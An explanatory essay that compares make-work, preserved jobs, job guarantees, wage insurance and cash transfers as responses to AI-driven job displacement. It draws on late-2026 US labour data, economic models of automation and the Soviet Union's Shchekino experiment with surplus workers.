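# What make-work policies in history teach about responding to AI labor displacement

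## What make-work, preserved jobs and cash transfers are

Make-work is paid work that exists mainly to give someone a job, whatever its output is worth. The term is usually scornful, but make-work can be useful. A river clean-up that a government starts in order to employ people is make-work, and it still makes the river cleaner. Governments, unions and firms have used make-work for well over a century when machines or slumps threatened jobs, either by creating new jobs or by refusing to end old ones. The main alternative is to let the job end and give the person money. AI systems can now do a good deal of office work, so the old argument over which response is better is relevant again.

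Firemen on American diesel locomotives held preserved jobs. Their work had been to shovel coal on steam locomotives, and although a diesel has no fire, agreements with the unions kept them in many diesel cabs for decades. Finland provides an example of cash transfers. In 2017 and 2018, its government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. They did not have to look for work, and those who found it kept the full payment.

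The railway paid the fireman's wage out of its revenue, so the money came from shippers and passengers through higher prices, or from shareholders through lower profits. The job also took up his working week, which he could have spent driving a bus or laying bricks. He got a wage, a regular shift, crewmates and a trade with some standing. The railway got a second person watching the signals, and the two sides argued for years about whether that was worth anything. The Finnish payment came from taxpayers and left the recipient's time free, but it did not provide a daily routine or a place to go. If the recipient took a job, the country also gained the output of that job.

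### The policies

The fireman held a preserved job, which is an existing job that law, contract or subsidy keeps going after technology or falling demand has made it unnecessary. A firm with many such jobs is overmanned, meaning it employs more people than it needs to produce its output with its current equipment. Critics call overmanning featherbedding when union work rules or laws impose it. A common compromise is attrition, in which the firm dismisses nobody but does not replace people who leave or retire.

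A job guarantee is a standing public offer of a paid job to everyone eligible who wants one. Kasy and Lehner write in *Welfare for the 21st century* that these jobs typically pay a living wage with basic benefits and are meant to be socially useful. Both are economists who have helped evaluate trials of guaranteed jobs and basic income, so they know the evidence well and are also reporting on their own studies. Eligibility can be narrow. MAGMA, the Austrian pilot they evaluated, offered jobs to residents of one municipality, Gramatneusiedl, once they had been out of work for nine months.

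Public works programmes are more limited. They offer temporary government-funded jobs, usually capped in number or duration, and don't promise work to everyone. The Works Progress Administration of the American New Deal is the best-known example. Some schemes fall in between, such as India's rural employment law of 2005, which promised work to any rural household that asked, but only up to 100 days a year.

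A cash transfer is money paid without requiring work in return. Universal basic income (UBI) is the broadest version, a regular payment to every resident or citizen whatever their income or employment. Kasy and Lehner point out that if progressive income taxes fund the payment, only people with low market incomes gain on balance. Other cash transfers, such as severance pay and unemployment benefits, go only to people who have lost jobs, though most unemployment benefits require recipients to look for work.

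Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. It pays nothing to those who stay out of work. Under a scheme that covers half the difference, someone who used to earn $1,000 a week and now earns $700 would receive another $150 a week.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a think-tank framework for AI and jobs, sorts policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Four plainer questions are more useful for reading the historical record.

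| Policy | Who pays | Old job or new | Voluntary? | Is the output wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved job | Customers or the employer; taxpayers if there is a subsidy | Old | For the worker, yes; often not for the employer | The product is; the extra worker's part in it mostly isn't |
| Job guarantee | Taxpayers | New | Yes | Meant to be; depends on the project |
| Public works programme | Taxpayers | New, temporary | Usually, unless benefits depend on it | Often, as with roads and schools |
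| UBI | Taxpayers | No job | Yes | No output required |
| Cash for displaced workers only | Taxpayers, or employers through severance | No job | Yes, often with a duty to search | No output required |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or a payroll levy | New, in the ordinary labour market | Yes | Yes, an employer pays for it |

Who notices the cost of a policy depends largely on who pays for it. A job guarantee is funded from the government budget, so legislators can debate its cost every year. A railway's customers pay for a preserved job through its prices, without seeing a separate charge. This distinction mostly disappears in a planned economy, because the state owns the firm and covers its losses.

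The choice recorded in the voluntary column is disputed. A government can make any public job an obligation by cutting off benefits for those who refuse it. One defence of this is that work makes people better off and the requirement gets more of them into work. Kasy and Lehner reject that argument, at least if welfare means utility, the economist's term for whatever people's own choices aim at. Someone who would gain from the job could already have chosen it, so the requirement only takes an option away. Their argument depends on people judging their own interests well, and someone worn down by years of rejected applications may not. But it does explain why take-up is such useful evidence. Almost everyone offered a job in the Austrian pilot accepted it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the unemployed want only the money.

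The hardest thing to establish is whether the output is wanted. Customers wanted the freight that the diesel train carried but had no use for the fireman's contribution. With guaranteed jobs there is often no price to go by, because nobody sells much of the work, such as tending a park or visiting the elderly.

### Three yardsticks

Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. A firm can raise its productivity by cutting unnecessary workers without raising the country's output. Suppose 100 railway workers move 1,000 wagons a day and ten of them are unnecessary. If the railway cuts those ten, its output per worker rises from 10 wagons to about 11. The country still moves the same amount of freight, and its output grows only if the ten find other work. So a study showing that an industry became more productive after shedding surplus workers doesn't establish that the country gained,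 because that also depends on where the workers went.

Net public cost is what a programme costs the state after subtracting benefits saved, taxes recovered and the sale of what participants produce, which together can be large. Kasy and Lehner put the net cost of the Austrian pilot at about €220 per participant per month, while participants' own incomes rose by €153. For cash transfers, the adjustment raises the cost instead. The German basic income trial paid people €1,200 a month for three years, and recipients shifted slightly towards part-time work. This cost the state about another €90 a month in lost taxes and social contributions, or 7.5% of the transfer.

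The €220 and €1,290 figures don't show that guaranteed jobs are better value than cash transfers. The Austrian participants were long-term unemployed, so their wages partly replaced benefits that the state would have paid anyway. The German recipients came from the wider population and got the money on top of whatever they had. It would be fairer to compare what the Austrian villagers gained from guaranteed jobs with what they would have gained from an extra €220 a month in cash.

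Net public cost also leaves out most of what a preserved job costs. When customers pay the fireman, the treasury spends nothing. If he would otherwise have been unemployed, it gains money, because it collects tax on his wage and pays him no benefits. This makes preserved jobs attractive to a government short of money, however much they cost everyone else.

The third yardstick, social effects, covers people's health, wellbeing, standing and relationships. Much of it concerns what the social psychologist Marie Jahoda called the latent benefits of work, which are the things a job provides besides pay, such as time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. Kasy and Lehner see these benefits as the main difference between the two policies they study. Cash brings autonomy and safety but does not by itself provide the latent benefits, and people differ in how much they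 lack them.

A guaranteed job or a basic income also gives workers bargaining power, because they can refuse private jobs that would leave them worse off. Kasy and Lehner stress that this holds even for workers who never take up the offer. Benefits that depend on having a job have the opposite effect, because a worker who quits loses the benefit along with the wage. By that reasoning, wage insurance does little to help a worker quit, and a preserved job does even less, because the worker benefits only by staying in it.

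All three yardsticks depend on distinguishing two kinds of job loss. Displacement happens when workers lose jobs, or aren't hired, because a machine or AI system does the task. Crowding-out happens when publicly funded jobs replace jobs that would have existed anyway. If a town lays off a gardener and then has a programme participant mow the same lawns, the programme is counted as creating one job, but the town has no more jobs than before. Counting participants misses this, so careful evaluations look at total employment in the area. The terms are easy to confuse because economists who evaluate job programmes, including Kasy and Lehner, often call crowding-out "displacement".

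### How far AI displacement had got by late 2026

The United States did not have mass unemployment at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million, down from 7.8 million.

Those figures make the job market look better than it is, because people who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. Together with the fall in unemployment, this implies that the number of people in work hardly changed. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. This doesn't show that AI was the cause, since retirement or lower immigration would also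 shrink the labour force. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in the article, called the same jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thinks most people who want a job already have one.

The stronger signs of AI's effect are in hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported its estimate that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* attributed the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" and named AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic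 hiring boom.

The 1.5 million figure is the gap between the data and a trend line, so it depends on which trend is chosen. It is not a count of people who lost their jobs to AI. It also matters that the estimate came from RAISE US. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the organization has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

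In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. It remained when they excluded technology firms and adjusted for exposure to interest rates, which weakens one of the rival explanations for the white-collar gap. But it shrank when they adjusted for education, and some of the divergence predates generative AI. They call the results descriptive, not causal.

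New graduates seem to be getting fewer jobs and worse ones. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that initial employment among the most AI-exposed graduates fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Other researchers have looked for this damage without finding it. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) examined June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among them did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not searching did not change that result. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment,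 according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the payroll count of programmers, earns less, and is not unemployed. The other two studies would pick up that person, but Fairlie and Wu would not. The effect may also be small so far, or much of it may have another cause. Together, the findings probably mean that by late 2026 AI had begun to make some office careers harder to enter, but had not yet pushed large numbers of people out of them.

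Several of the policies above fit that pattern poorly because they assume a person has a job to lose. Preserving jobs protects people already employed at the firm, the group for whom the payroll data show no gap. Wage insurance requires an old wage to compare with the new one, and severance requires a dismissal. A 23-year-old who has never been hired has neither, but could receive a basic income, or use a job guarantee if its eligibility rules did not require a work history.

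## What economic theory predicts

Suppose an employer pays a worker $40,000 a year to do a job that a machine could do for $8,000, and the community wants the worker to keep that income. Keeping the worker in the job costs $40,000 a year. Using the machine and paying the worker $40,000 in cash costs $48,000 and frees the worker's time. A third option is to use the machine and offer the worker a public job at the old wage. If that job requires $8,000 in supervision and equipment and the work is worth $15,000 to the public, the net cost, including the machine, is $41,000.

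On these figures, preserving the job is cheapest. But they count the worker's free time as worth nothing, and the ranking turns on that.

The worker gets $40,000 in every case, so the options differ only in what the community gets for a year of the worker's time. The preserved job gives it $8,000, the cost of the machine it did not have to buy. The goods may sell for far more, but the machine would have made the same goods. The public job gives it $7,000, the value of the work minus the overhead. Cash gives it the value of whatever the worker does with the year, such as another job, caring for a parent, or rest. If that is worth more than $8,000, cash is the better choice even though it costs more. A worker who produced $25,000 of output elsewhere would leave the community $17,000 better off than the preserved job would.

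| | Machine costs $8,000 | Machine costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old job | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Machine plus cash | $48,000, minus the value of the freed time | $41,000, minus the value of the freed time |
| Machine plus public job | $41,000 | $34,000 |

A preserved job contributes less as machines get cheaper. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes the cost of a machine as a ceiling on the competitive wage for the same job. In this example the ceiling is $8,000, so the other $32,000 of the wage is a transfer that the worker receives for turning up. The paper also considers a case in which the cost of replacing human labour halves every two years. At that pace, the cost of the machine and the contribution of the preserved job would both fall to $1,000 after six years. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly presents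 a model in which the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall in absolute terms even while the economy's total output rises.

Keeping a fireman on a diesel locomotive saved the railway no machine costs, because it had already bought the locomotive. His only contribution was whatever a second lookout was worth.

The value of free time varies widely from person to person. A 30-year-old in a city with plenty of vacancies may soon find work that produces more than the old job did. A 60-year-old in a town with one large employer may find nothing, and long unemployment harms some people so much that their free time has negative value to them. The same calculation can therefore favour cash for one worker and a job for another.

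### What delay costs, and when it helps

The example covers a single year, but preserving a job also delays adoption of the machine. An office that waits five years to adopt AI also waits five years to reorganize around it. The losses are larger the faster the technology improves and the longer the worker has until retirement, which might be five years for a 60-year-old and forty for a 25-year-old.

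Some economists nevertheless want to slow automation down. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) summarize several of their arguments in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Beraja and Zorzi found that automation is inefficient when displaced workers cannot borrow enough to get by while changing occupations, because firms ignore the hardship this causes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that the best tax on robots falls to zero over time, as displaced workers retire and new ones choose occupations knowing what machines can do.

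Both arguments support slowing the change while people adjust, but not keeping the jobs permanently. Cutting jobs through attrition follows much the same timetable. It protects the people who trained for a job before anyone knew a machine would do it, without drawing new people in.

### Work as a test of need

The example also assumed that the community knows who needs the money. When it doesn't, a work requirement can keep out people who do not need help. Someone who could earn $55,000 elsewhere would accept an extra $40,000 in cash but would turn down a full-time public job that pays $40,000. British administrators in colonial India relied on this reasoning when they used public works to relieve famines.

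Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, worked out when requiring welfare recipients to work saves money, even if the work is useless. In their model, the government wants to bring everyone up to a minimum income as cheaply as possible but cannot tell who has low earning power.

Suppose a government wants to guarantee 100 people a minimum weekly income but cannot observe what they earn. Half can earn $5 an hour and fall $70 a week short of the minimum. The other half can earn $12 an hour and are above it. If the government offers $70 in cash, all 100 will claim it, which costs $7,000 a week. If it instead pays $120 for ten hours of work that produces nothing, the better-paid people would have to give up $120 of earnings to collect it, so they gain nothing by claiming. The poor give up $50, end up $70 ahead and reach the minimum. The cost falls to $6,000 a week.

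The saving depends on how many people are poor. If 70 of the 100 were, the work scheme would cost $8,400, and it would be cheaper to give everyone the cash. The poor could have spent the ten hours earning money, so they need a bigger payment under the work scheme to reach the same income. Besley and Coate show that the work requirement is sure to be cheaper if the low wage is less than the high wage multiplied by the share of people who aren't poor. The low wage of $5 meets this condition when half the group is poor, because the limit is $6, but not when 70% are poor, because the limit falls to $3.60.

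Besley and Coate themselves list several weaknesses of a work requirement. It shuts out people who cannot work but whose condition is hard for officials to verify, such as those with bad backs or some mental illnesses. If people are poor because they particularly dislike work, it drives away the group it was meant to reach. It is also less useful where the government can see what people earn, because someone who wants to pass as poor then has to cut their real earnings. A subsidy for low earnings could do some of the same sorting without taking people out of ordinary jobs.

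The argument therefore fits a poor country with few tax records better than a rich one. It still has some force in rich countries, because a laid-off accountant's tax record shows what the accountant used to earn but not what jobs the accountant could get now.

### Who gains from a condition

Besley and Coate judge a work requirement by its cost to the government. Kasy and Lehner consider the recipient, and object that a worker who could have the $40,000 either way gains nothing from having to take the public job. Their objection holds only if people choose what is best for them.

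Kasy and Lehner have a second argument that doesn't need this assumption. Autonomy may be valuable in itself, even when people use it badly. They cite Amartya Sen, who proposed judging welfare by people's capabilities instead of by how well their preferences are satisfied. They also cite psychological evidence that people feel better when they feel in control of their lives.

Neither argument counts against public jobs as such. People can choose a job only if someone offers them one, and giving them cash does not make employers hire someone they keep rejecting. Kasy and Lehner therefore want both a basic income as a floor for everyone and guaranteed jobs for people who lack the social contact and routine that work provides.

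Korinek and Juelfs consider the harder case, in which people make poor choices about work. They start from the fact that people value jobs very differently. Some workers get so much from work besides pay that they would need more than their wage to give it up. If the worker in the example would need $45,000 to leave willingly, the cash option costs $53,000. If the worker dislikes the job and would leave for $30,000, the cash option costs $38,000, which is less than the cost of preserving the job.

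Korinek and Juelfs suspect that the second kind of worker is common. They cite a Gallup survey in which about 65% of American employees were either not engaged or actively disengaged at work. This is weak evidence, since someone can be bored at work and still be glad to have somewhere to go.

The case for subsidizing work rests on benefits that workers don't consider when deciding whether to take a job. Some go to other people, since friendships at work depend on colleagues being there and widespread satisfactory employment may make politics more stable. Workers can also misjudge what a job would do for them. Korinek and Juelfs describe a person who lets the days pass in loneliness but would be happier with a regular schedule and company. Enjoying work isn't by itself a reason for the government to subsidize it, because people with enough other income can work for low pay if they like it.

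In the model, the right subsidy for working equals the benefit to others plus the part of the worker's own benefit that the worker fails to see. If these came to $10,000 a year, they would justify tying only $10,000 of the $32,000 gap between the wage and the machine's cost to a job. The other $22,000 could come as cash with no conditions.

Work can also have harmful effects that justify taxing it instead of subsidising it. Commuters slow each other down, and some people work long hours when they would be happier at home with their families. Korinek and Juelfs expect people to disagree about which of these effects matter, and they are wary of letting some people impose their answer on others. They favour an unconditional basic income in the long run if machines make human labour uneconomic, with public support during the transition for jobs that people want.

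They think society could find other ways to provide what work now provides, and point out that retirement on average makes people happier while unemployment makes them less happy. The comparison is encouraging, but retirees usually stop after a full career and alongside people their age. A 30-year-old who stopped work would not have had a full career, and would have the company of peers only if most other 30-year-olds had stopped too.

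### Why firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that laying off workers can be the wrong decision even for the firms' owners. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces other firms' sales.

To apply the paper's model to the same wage and machine cost, suppose ten identical firms share a market and each saves $32,000 for every job it automates. In one of the paper's illustrations, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. A worker who loses a $40,000 job is then left $28,000 short, which reduces the firms' combined sales by $14,000. The ten firms split that loss equally, so the firm that cut the job keeps the whole saving but loses only $1,400 in sales, while the other nine lose $12,600 between them.

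Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so suppose the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to $40,000 for the hardest. Each firm will automate 76.5% of its jobs, stopping when that cost reaches $30,600, which is its saving minus its own lost sales. If the ten firms decided together, they would subtract the full $14,000 in lost sales across all of them and stop when the cost reached $18,000, after automating 45% of jobs.

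Let s be the saving per job, d the sales lost by all firms together, N the number of firms and k the cost of automating the hardest job. Each firm automates a share (s − d/N)/k of its jobs, while the share that maximizes the firms' joint profit is (s − d)/k. The two shares are equal for a monopolist because it bears the whole loss itself, and the gap between them widens as the number of firms grows.

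All ten firms would earn more if each automated only 45% of jobs, and workers would keep more of their income. But a firm that automated less on its own would give up savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. Automating 76.5% of jobs is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so firms would do it even if they foresaw the harm.

A UBI does not change that choice. It raises sales for all ten firms and makes both workers and firms better off, but it pays people the same whether or not they have jobs. A firm that cuts a job still saves $32,000 and loses $1,400 in sales, so it cuts as many jobs as before.

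Income replacement works differently because only displaced workers receive it. Suppose publicly funded benefits raised the share of lost income that workers recover from 30% to 80%. Each lost job would then remove only $4,000 from combined sales. Firms would automate 79% of jobs, up from 76.5%, because their own layoffs would cost them less. But the level of automation that is best for everyone jointly would rise from 45% to 70%, because layoffs would do less damage to everyone else. The excess would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 9, and full replacement would eliminate it.

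In the model, a preserved job helps other firms because the worker spends the wage. A displaced worker who received the same $40,000 in cash would spend it too, which weakens the model as an argument for preserving jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead recommend taxing each automated job by the loss it imposes on other firms, $12,600 in this example. With this tax, firms would stop automating at 45%.

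They caution that their result applies to the UBI they modelled and not to all designs. They also say they have identified a "structural vulnerability", not an active crisis. If displaced workers find comparable jobs quickly, the effect may be too small to detect. American payroll data for 2026 are consistent with this so far, as they show no economy-wide displacement.

Economists also disagree about how much spending would be lost. Korinek and Juelfs had already rejected the broader claim that an economy cannot function without wage-earners' demand. Owners of capital, people on benefits and governments can also spend, and firms can buy from one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make a narrower claim, and find that spending by owners reduces the gap but does not close it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) quantifies a related model in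 which gains in demand offset most of the loss to exposed workers, but concentrated share ownership limits how much of the income from AI gets spent.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) offers a better argument for keeping existing workers. It models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a team of specialists alongside it. A team earns the firm a wider margin, but its payroll is a fixed cost that pays off only when business is good. AI fees rise and fall with orders, and the money spent on them leaves the region.

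If most firms keep their teams, the wages they pay sustain enough local spending to make keeping the teams profitable. If most firms cut their teams, local spending falls until cutting is the more profitable choice for each firm. Either situation can last, and firms' expectations can determine which one occurs. Every firm earns more when all keep their teams, but once most have cut, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money.

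In this model, a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams can be enough to bring teams back, provided firms also expect the recovery. The payment ends once the teams return. Because recruiting and training a new team is expensive, under some conditions the best policy is simply to preserve the remaining workforce.

These retained specialists are not doing make-work, however, because Banerjee and Wang assume that a team either improves the service or reduces the amount of AI each job uses. If AI alone could do the work equally well at the same cost per job, firms would have no reason to keep the team, even in a booming market.

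## Guaranteed employment in the Soviet economy

For decades, the Soviet Union kept surplus workers in factories across its whole economy. Its government stopped paying unemployment benefits in October 1930 and declared that socialism had abolished unemployment. The constitution later gave every citizen a right to work. In practice workers had a stronger right, which *Labor Markets in the USSR* (Granick 1979) describes as a property right in their existing jobs. They could nearly always stay in the same trade at the same enterprise for as long as they wanted.

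The Soviet state relied on ordinary factories to keep their workers and take in others, so most of its make-work consisted of factories employing more people than they needed. Unlike the job guarantees that economists now propose, the Soviet system had no separate set of public jobs for people without work.

### Why factories kept workers they did not need

Planners gave each enterprise a wage fund, a ceiling on its total pay. They calculated it by taking the number of workers the enterprise was supposed to have in each trade and grade, applying national pay scales, and adding a percentage for bonuses and piece rates. Granick notes that the workers' productivity hardly entered into this calculation.

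If a factory had 1,000 workers who each earned 100 roubles a month, its monthly wage fund was 100,000 roubles. If its manager found a way to run it with 900 workers, the planners would in time cut the fund to 90,000 roubles, and the remaining workers would be doing more work for the same pay. The manager could share out the savings until the end of the year, but such gains largely disappeared with the next year's plan, so neither the manager nor the workers had much reason to look for savings.

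Managers wanted spare workers because they had output targets to meet. Supplies came late and machines broke down, and a factory with extra workers could catch up afterwards. Managers also claimed to be short of labour when they bargained with their ministries over targets. *The Shchekino Experiment* (Arnot, 1985) quotes Soviet critics who pointed out that dismissing workers would have undermined this claim.

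In a market economy, the cost of idle workers eventually threatens a firm's survival. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the absence of this threat a "soft budget constraint". If the state reliably rescues enterprises that lose money, through subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or higher prices for their products, managers worry less about what their inputs cost. Soviet managers still had to keep within the wage fund, so they could not just pay people more. But they could get a bigger fund by justifying more posts, and nobody would close the factory if those posts lost money.

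Law and custom almost ruled out dismissals, and an enterprise that cut staff had to find them new jobs. The economist E. Manevich proposed in 1965 and again in 1969 that special agencies take over this duty and that the state support workers between jobs. According to Nintil's *The Soviet Union*, a 2016 blog essay that summarizes books by Kornai and J. L. Porket, the government rejected the idea because it would have meant admitting that unemployment existed.

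Machines still eliminated jobs. *Using Manpower Released Due to Technical Progress*, by the Soviet economists Iagodkin and Maslova (1965), reports that between 1958 and 1962 employment fell by 94,400 in the coal industry and by 112,700 in timber cutting, though it attributes part of the fall in coal to the switch to oil and gas. Most people who lost their jobs moved to another post at the same enterprise. In 1961, enterprises under the Cheliabinsk economic council eliminated the jobs of 15,500 people, only 3,000 of whom left their employers. Finding people new jobs was harder in small and medium-sized towns, which got little of the new investment.

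### A shortage of workers and a surplus of them

Soviet managers complained constantly of a labour shortage even though the economy was full of surplus workers, because each factory that hoarded workers left fewer for the others. Suppose ten factories share 1,000 workers, and each needs 88 on an ordinary day but wants 105 to be safe. Together they need 880, so 120 workers are surplus, but they want 1,050, so they also advertise 50 vacancies. Every manager sees a shortage and so has a good reason to hoard.

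Poland, which had a similar system, once had more than 90 vacancies for every job seeker, according to Nintil. But vacancy counts probably exaggerated the labour shortage. Granick reports that in 1973 Soviet employers did not hire 26% of the people labour offices sent to fill vacancies the employers had reported. Some of those people may have had the wrong skills, but an enterprise could also want more workers than its wage fund would cover.

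Porket estimated that surplus workers made up 10% to 15% of the workforce. Nintil, which reports the figure, gives no method for it. The number of workers that enterprises let go when the rules changed gives the estimate some support. Arnot found that the eight plants that first copied an experiment at Shchekino, a chemical works, shed between 7% and 17% of their staff, with an average of about 13%. A group of 25 petrochemical enterprises shed 11.6%. These plants may have had more surplus workers than most, but they may also have kept some of them.

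The surplus looks far larger by foreign standards. Shchekino installed equipment similar in design to that of Dutch and Italian chemical firms. The plans called for 278 operators and technicians, but Shchekino employed 806. Part of that gap may reflect worse supplies and more breakdowns, which would have created real work for some of the extra people.

Open unemployment, meaning people who wanted a job and had none, was low. The official rate was zero because nobody could register as unemployed. Nintil puts the rate below 5%, even after counting people the official figures left out. Turnover could account for much of this unemployment. According to Granick, about 30% of Soviet workers left their jobs each year for one reason or another. If they each spent three to five weeks between jobs, 1.7% to 2.9% of the workforce would be out of work at any time.

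Young people had a harder time finding work. Figures attributed to the state planning agency put unemployment among 16- and 17-year-olds in medium-sized towns at 25.2% in 1965, against 1.7% for other age groups. Nintil cautions that the scholar who reported these figures did not document them. But under-18s worked shorter hours for full pay, so employers preferred older workers, and the government imposed hiring quotas in response.

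### The Shchekino experiment

In 1967 the government tried changing the wage fund rule. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin wanted an enterprise to produce more with fewer people, and officials chose the Shchekino Chemical Combine, a fertilizer producer south of Moscow. They froze its wage fund at the 1967 level from 1968 to 1970, regardless of how many workers it employed. The combine could use the wages it saved to build housing and other facilities, and to give workers who took on extra duties up to 30% more than their basic pay.

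In the example above, if the enterprise cut its workforce from 1,000 to 900, a frozen fund of 100,000 roubles would pay each remaining worker 111 roubles instead of 100. Both the managers and the remaining workers would gain from the cut.

The experiment began in August 1967. Managers merged workshops, set work quotas for people who had never had any, and above all combined jobs. Electricians in the water supply shop also worked as drivers. In the methanol shop, workers realized that if everyone learned to watch more than one control panel, the shop could run with eight fewer people. According to Arnot, combined jobs and wider areas of responsibility accounted for 433 of the 987 workers released by the end of 1969, while mechanization accounted for very few.

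Within four years the combine had released 1,039 of its 6,800 workers, according to its director, Petr Sharov. That is about 15%, or about 13% of the average staff of 7,906 that Nealy (2022), in *Making Socialism Work*, found in the combine's report for 1967.

Workers who were "released" usually stayed in work. Of the first 800, 439 filled vacant posts at the combine and 132 went to a synthetic fibre factory that was opening nearby. Another 96 left voluntarily, and Arnot counts only 50 as redundant. Sharov acknowledged that the combine did not have to worry about where people would go because the new factory needed several thousand workers.

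Workers were still uneasy, and described colleagues as having "fallen under the experiment", as if under a train. Only seven of the 515 people released in the first year appealed to their trade union, but more than 100 ignored the combine's help and looked for new jobs themselves. Soviet enterprises provided housing, clinics and holiday camps to their own staff, so those who left lost access to benefits that their departure had helped to pay for.

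### How much did productivity rise?

Sharov reported that labour productivity rose 226% in four years. He probably meant that it reached 226% of its earlier level, a rise of 126%. Arnot cites Soviet sources that put the increase from 1966 to 1970 at 140%. Nealy found increases of 52.3% for 1967, 22.4% for 1968 and 11.6% for each of the next two years. The table lists all four as increases over 1966, but they make sense only as yearly rises. The first two compound to 86%, almost the same as the 87% Arnot gives for the first two years, and all four compound to 132%.

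Even 130% is far more than staff cuts alone could achieve, since making the same amount with 15% fewer workers raises output per worker by only 18%. The rest came from higher output, which doubled over the period. The combine was adding so much equipment that it would normally have needed 20% more repair staff in 1968 and 1969, so a good part of the extra output may have come from investment that would have gone ahead anyway.

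The combine also started from a low point, having met only 63% of its productivity target in 1965, the worst result among 20 enterprises in the nitrogen industry. Its biggest improvement came in 1967, although the experiment covered less than five months of that year and average staff numbers fell by just 1%. Recovery from earlier poor performance would explain this better than the release of surplus workers. But in 1968, the experiment's first full year, the combine's productivity rose 22.4%, compared with an industry average of about 7%, which suggests that the general trend doesn't fully explain the gain.

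All these figures came from the enterprise or from officials who wanted the experiment to succeed. The archives confirm what the combine reported, but not that the reports were accurate. Some of the reported gains were also smaller than they sound. The time lost to idleness and absence fell from 1,276 hours a day in 1966 to 363 in 1970, which saved about seven or eight minutes a day for each of the 7,000 to 8,000 workers.

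The enterprises that copied Shchekino give a more believable estimate. By 1971 more than 120 enterprises with 700,000 workers had done so, and Arnot reports that their productivity had risen by 22% on average, 10 percentage points more than planned. Planned growth is a poor substitute for a comparison group, since managers tried to get easy plans. But a one-off gain of 10% to 15% is about what one would expect from enterprises that shed roughly an eighth of their staff and kept production going.

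Soviet economists credited the higher pay with making people work harder. Arnot doubts this, because by the start of 1969 only a little over a third of the remaining workers were getting any extra money. The average payment was about 12 roubles a month, or 9% of the average wage, which would have bought six kilograms of beef at the official price, if beef was available. Arnot thinks people worked harder mainly because they were afraid of being the next to lose their jobs.

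That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Arnot cites a fall in staff turnover from 17.3% to 10.4% within a year as one sign of better discipline, but the annual reports that Nealy used show turnover close to 10% throughout, including the year before the experiment. If Arnot is right, the experiment succeeded by taking away some of the security that the Soviet system was supposed to provide.

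### Why it stalled

The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the experiment in October 1969. By the mid-1980s, over 11,000 enterprises with more than 21 million workers had adopted some version of it on paper. But the later versions were much weaker. In 1978, the participating enterprises employed about 15.5 million people and released just over 180,000, or 1.2%.

At Shchekino itself the effect faded. The combine released about 1,000 people in the first 27 months and only about 500 in the next eight years. By the experiment's tenth anniversary, it was one of the laggards of its region and unlikely to meet its plan. Some slowing was inevitable because each release left fewer surplus workers. The gain would therefore have shrunk whether it came from higher pay or from fear.

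The rest of the planning system also worked against the experiment. Managers' salaries and part of the enterprise's bonus money depended on the size of the workforce, so a manager who cut staff could lose income. Enterprises needed their ministry's support and a stable plan, and could not count on either. The rules also rewarded past waste, since badly run plants had more people to release. In 1973 the government let all enterprises use some of the pay incentives without adopting the rest of the method, so they had much less reason to do the difficult part.

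Officials responded mainly by rewriting the regulations. Arnot observes in *The Shchekino Experiment and the Logic of Soviet Planning* that this implied they saw the problem as purely administrative. Some thought the problem was smaller than the numbers suggested. The steel minister said that most of the ministry's enterprises used the method without being officially counted.

Granick thinks the deeper problem was that extending the experiment to the whole economy, with strong incentives, would have caused the unemployment that Soviet leaders were determined to avoid. When one Soviet enterprise stopped hiring, its neighbours took on the people looking for work, which they could do because extra workers cost them little. If every enterprise could keep the wages it saved by employing fewer people, none would want to take them on. The experiment could therefore work at a few hundred plants that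 had growing neighbours, but not everywhere at once.

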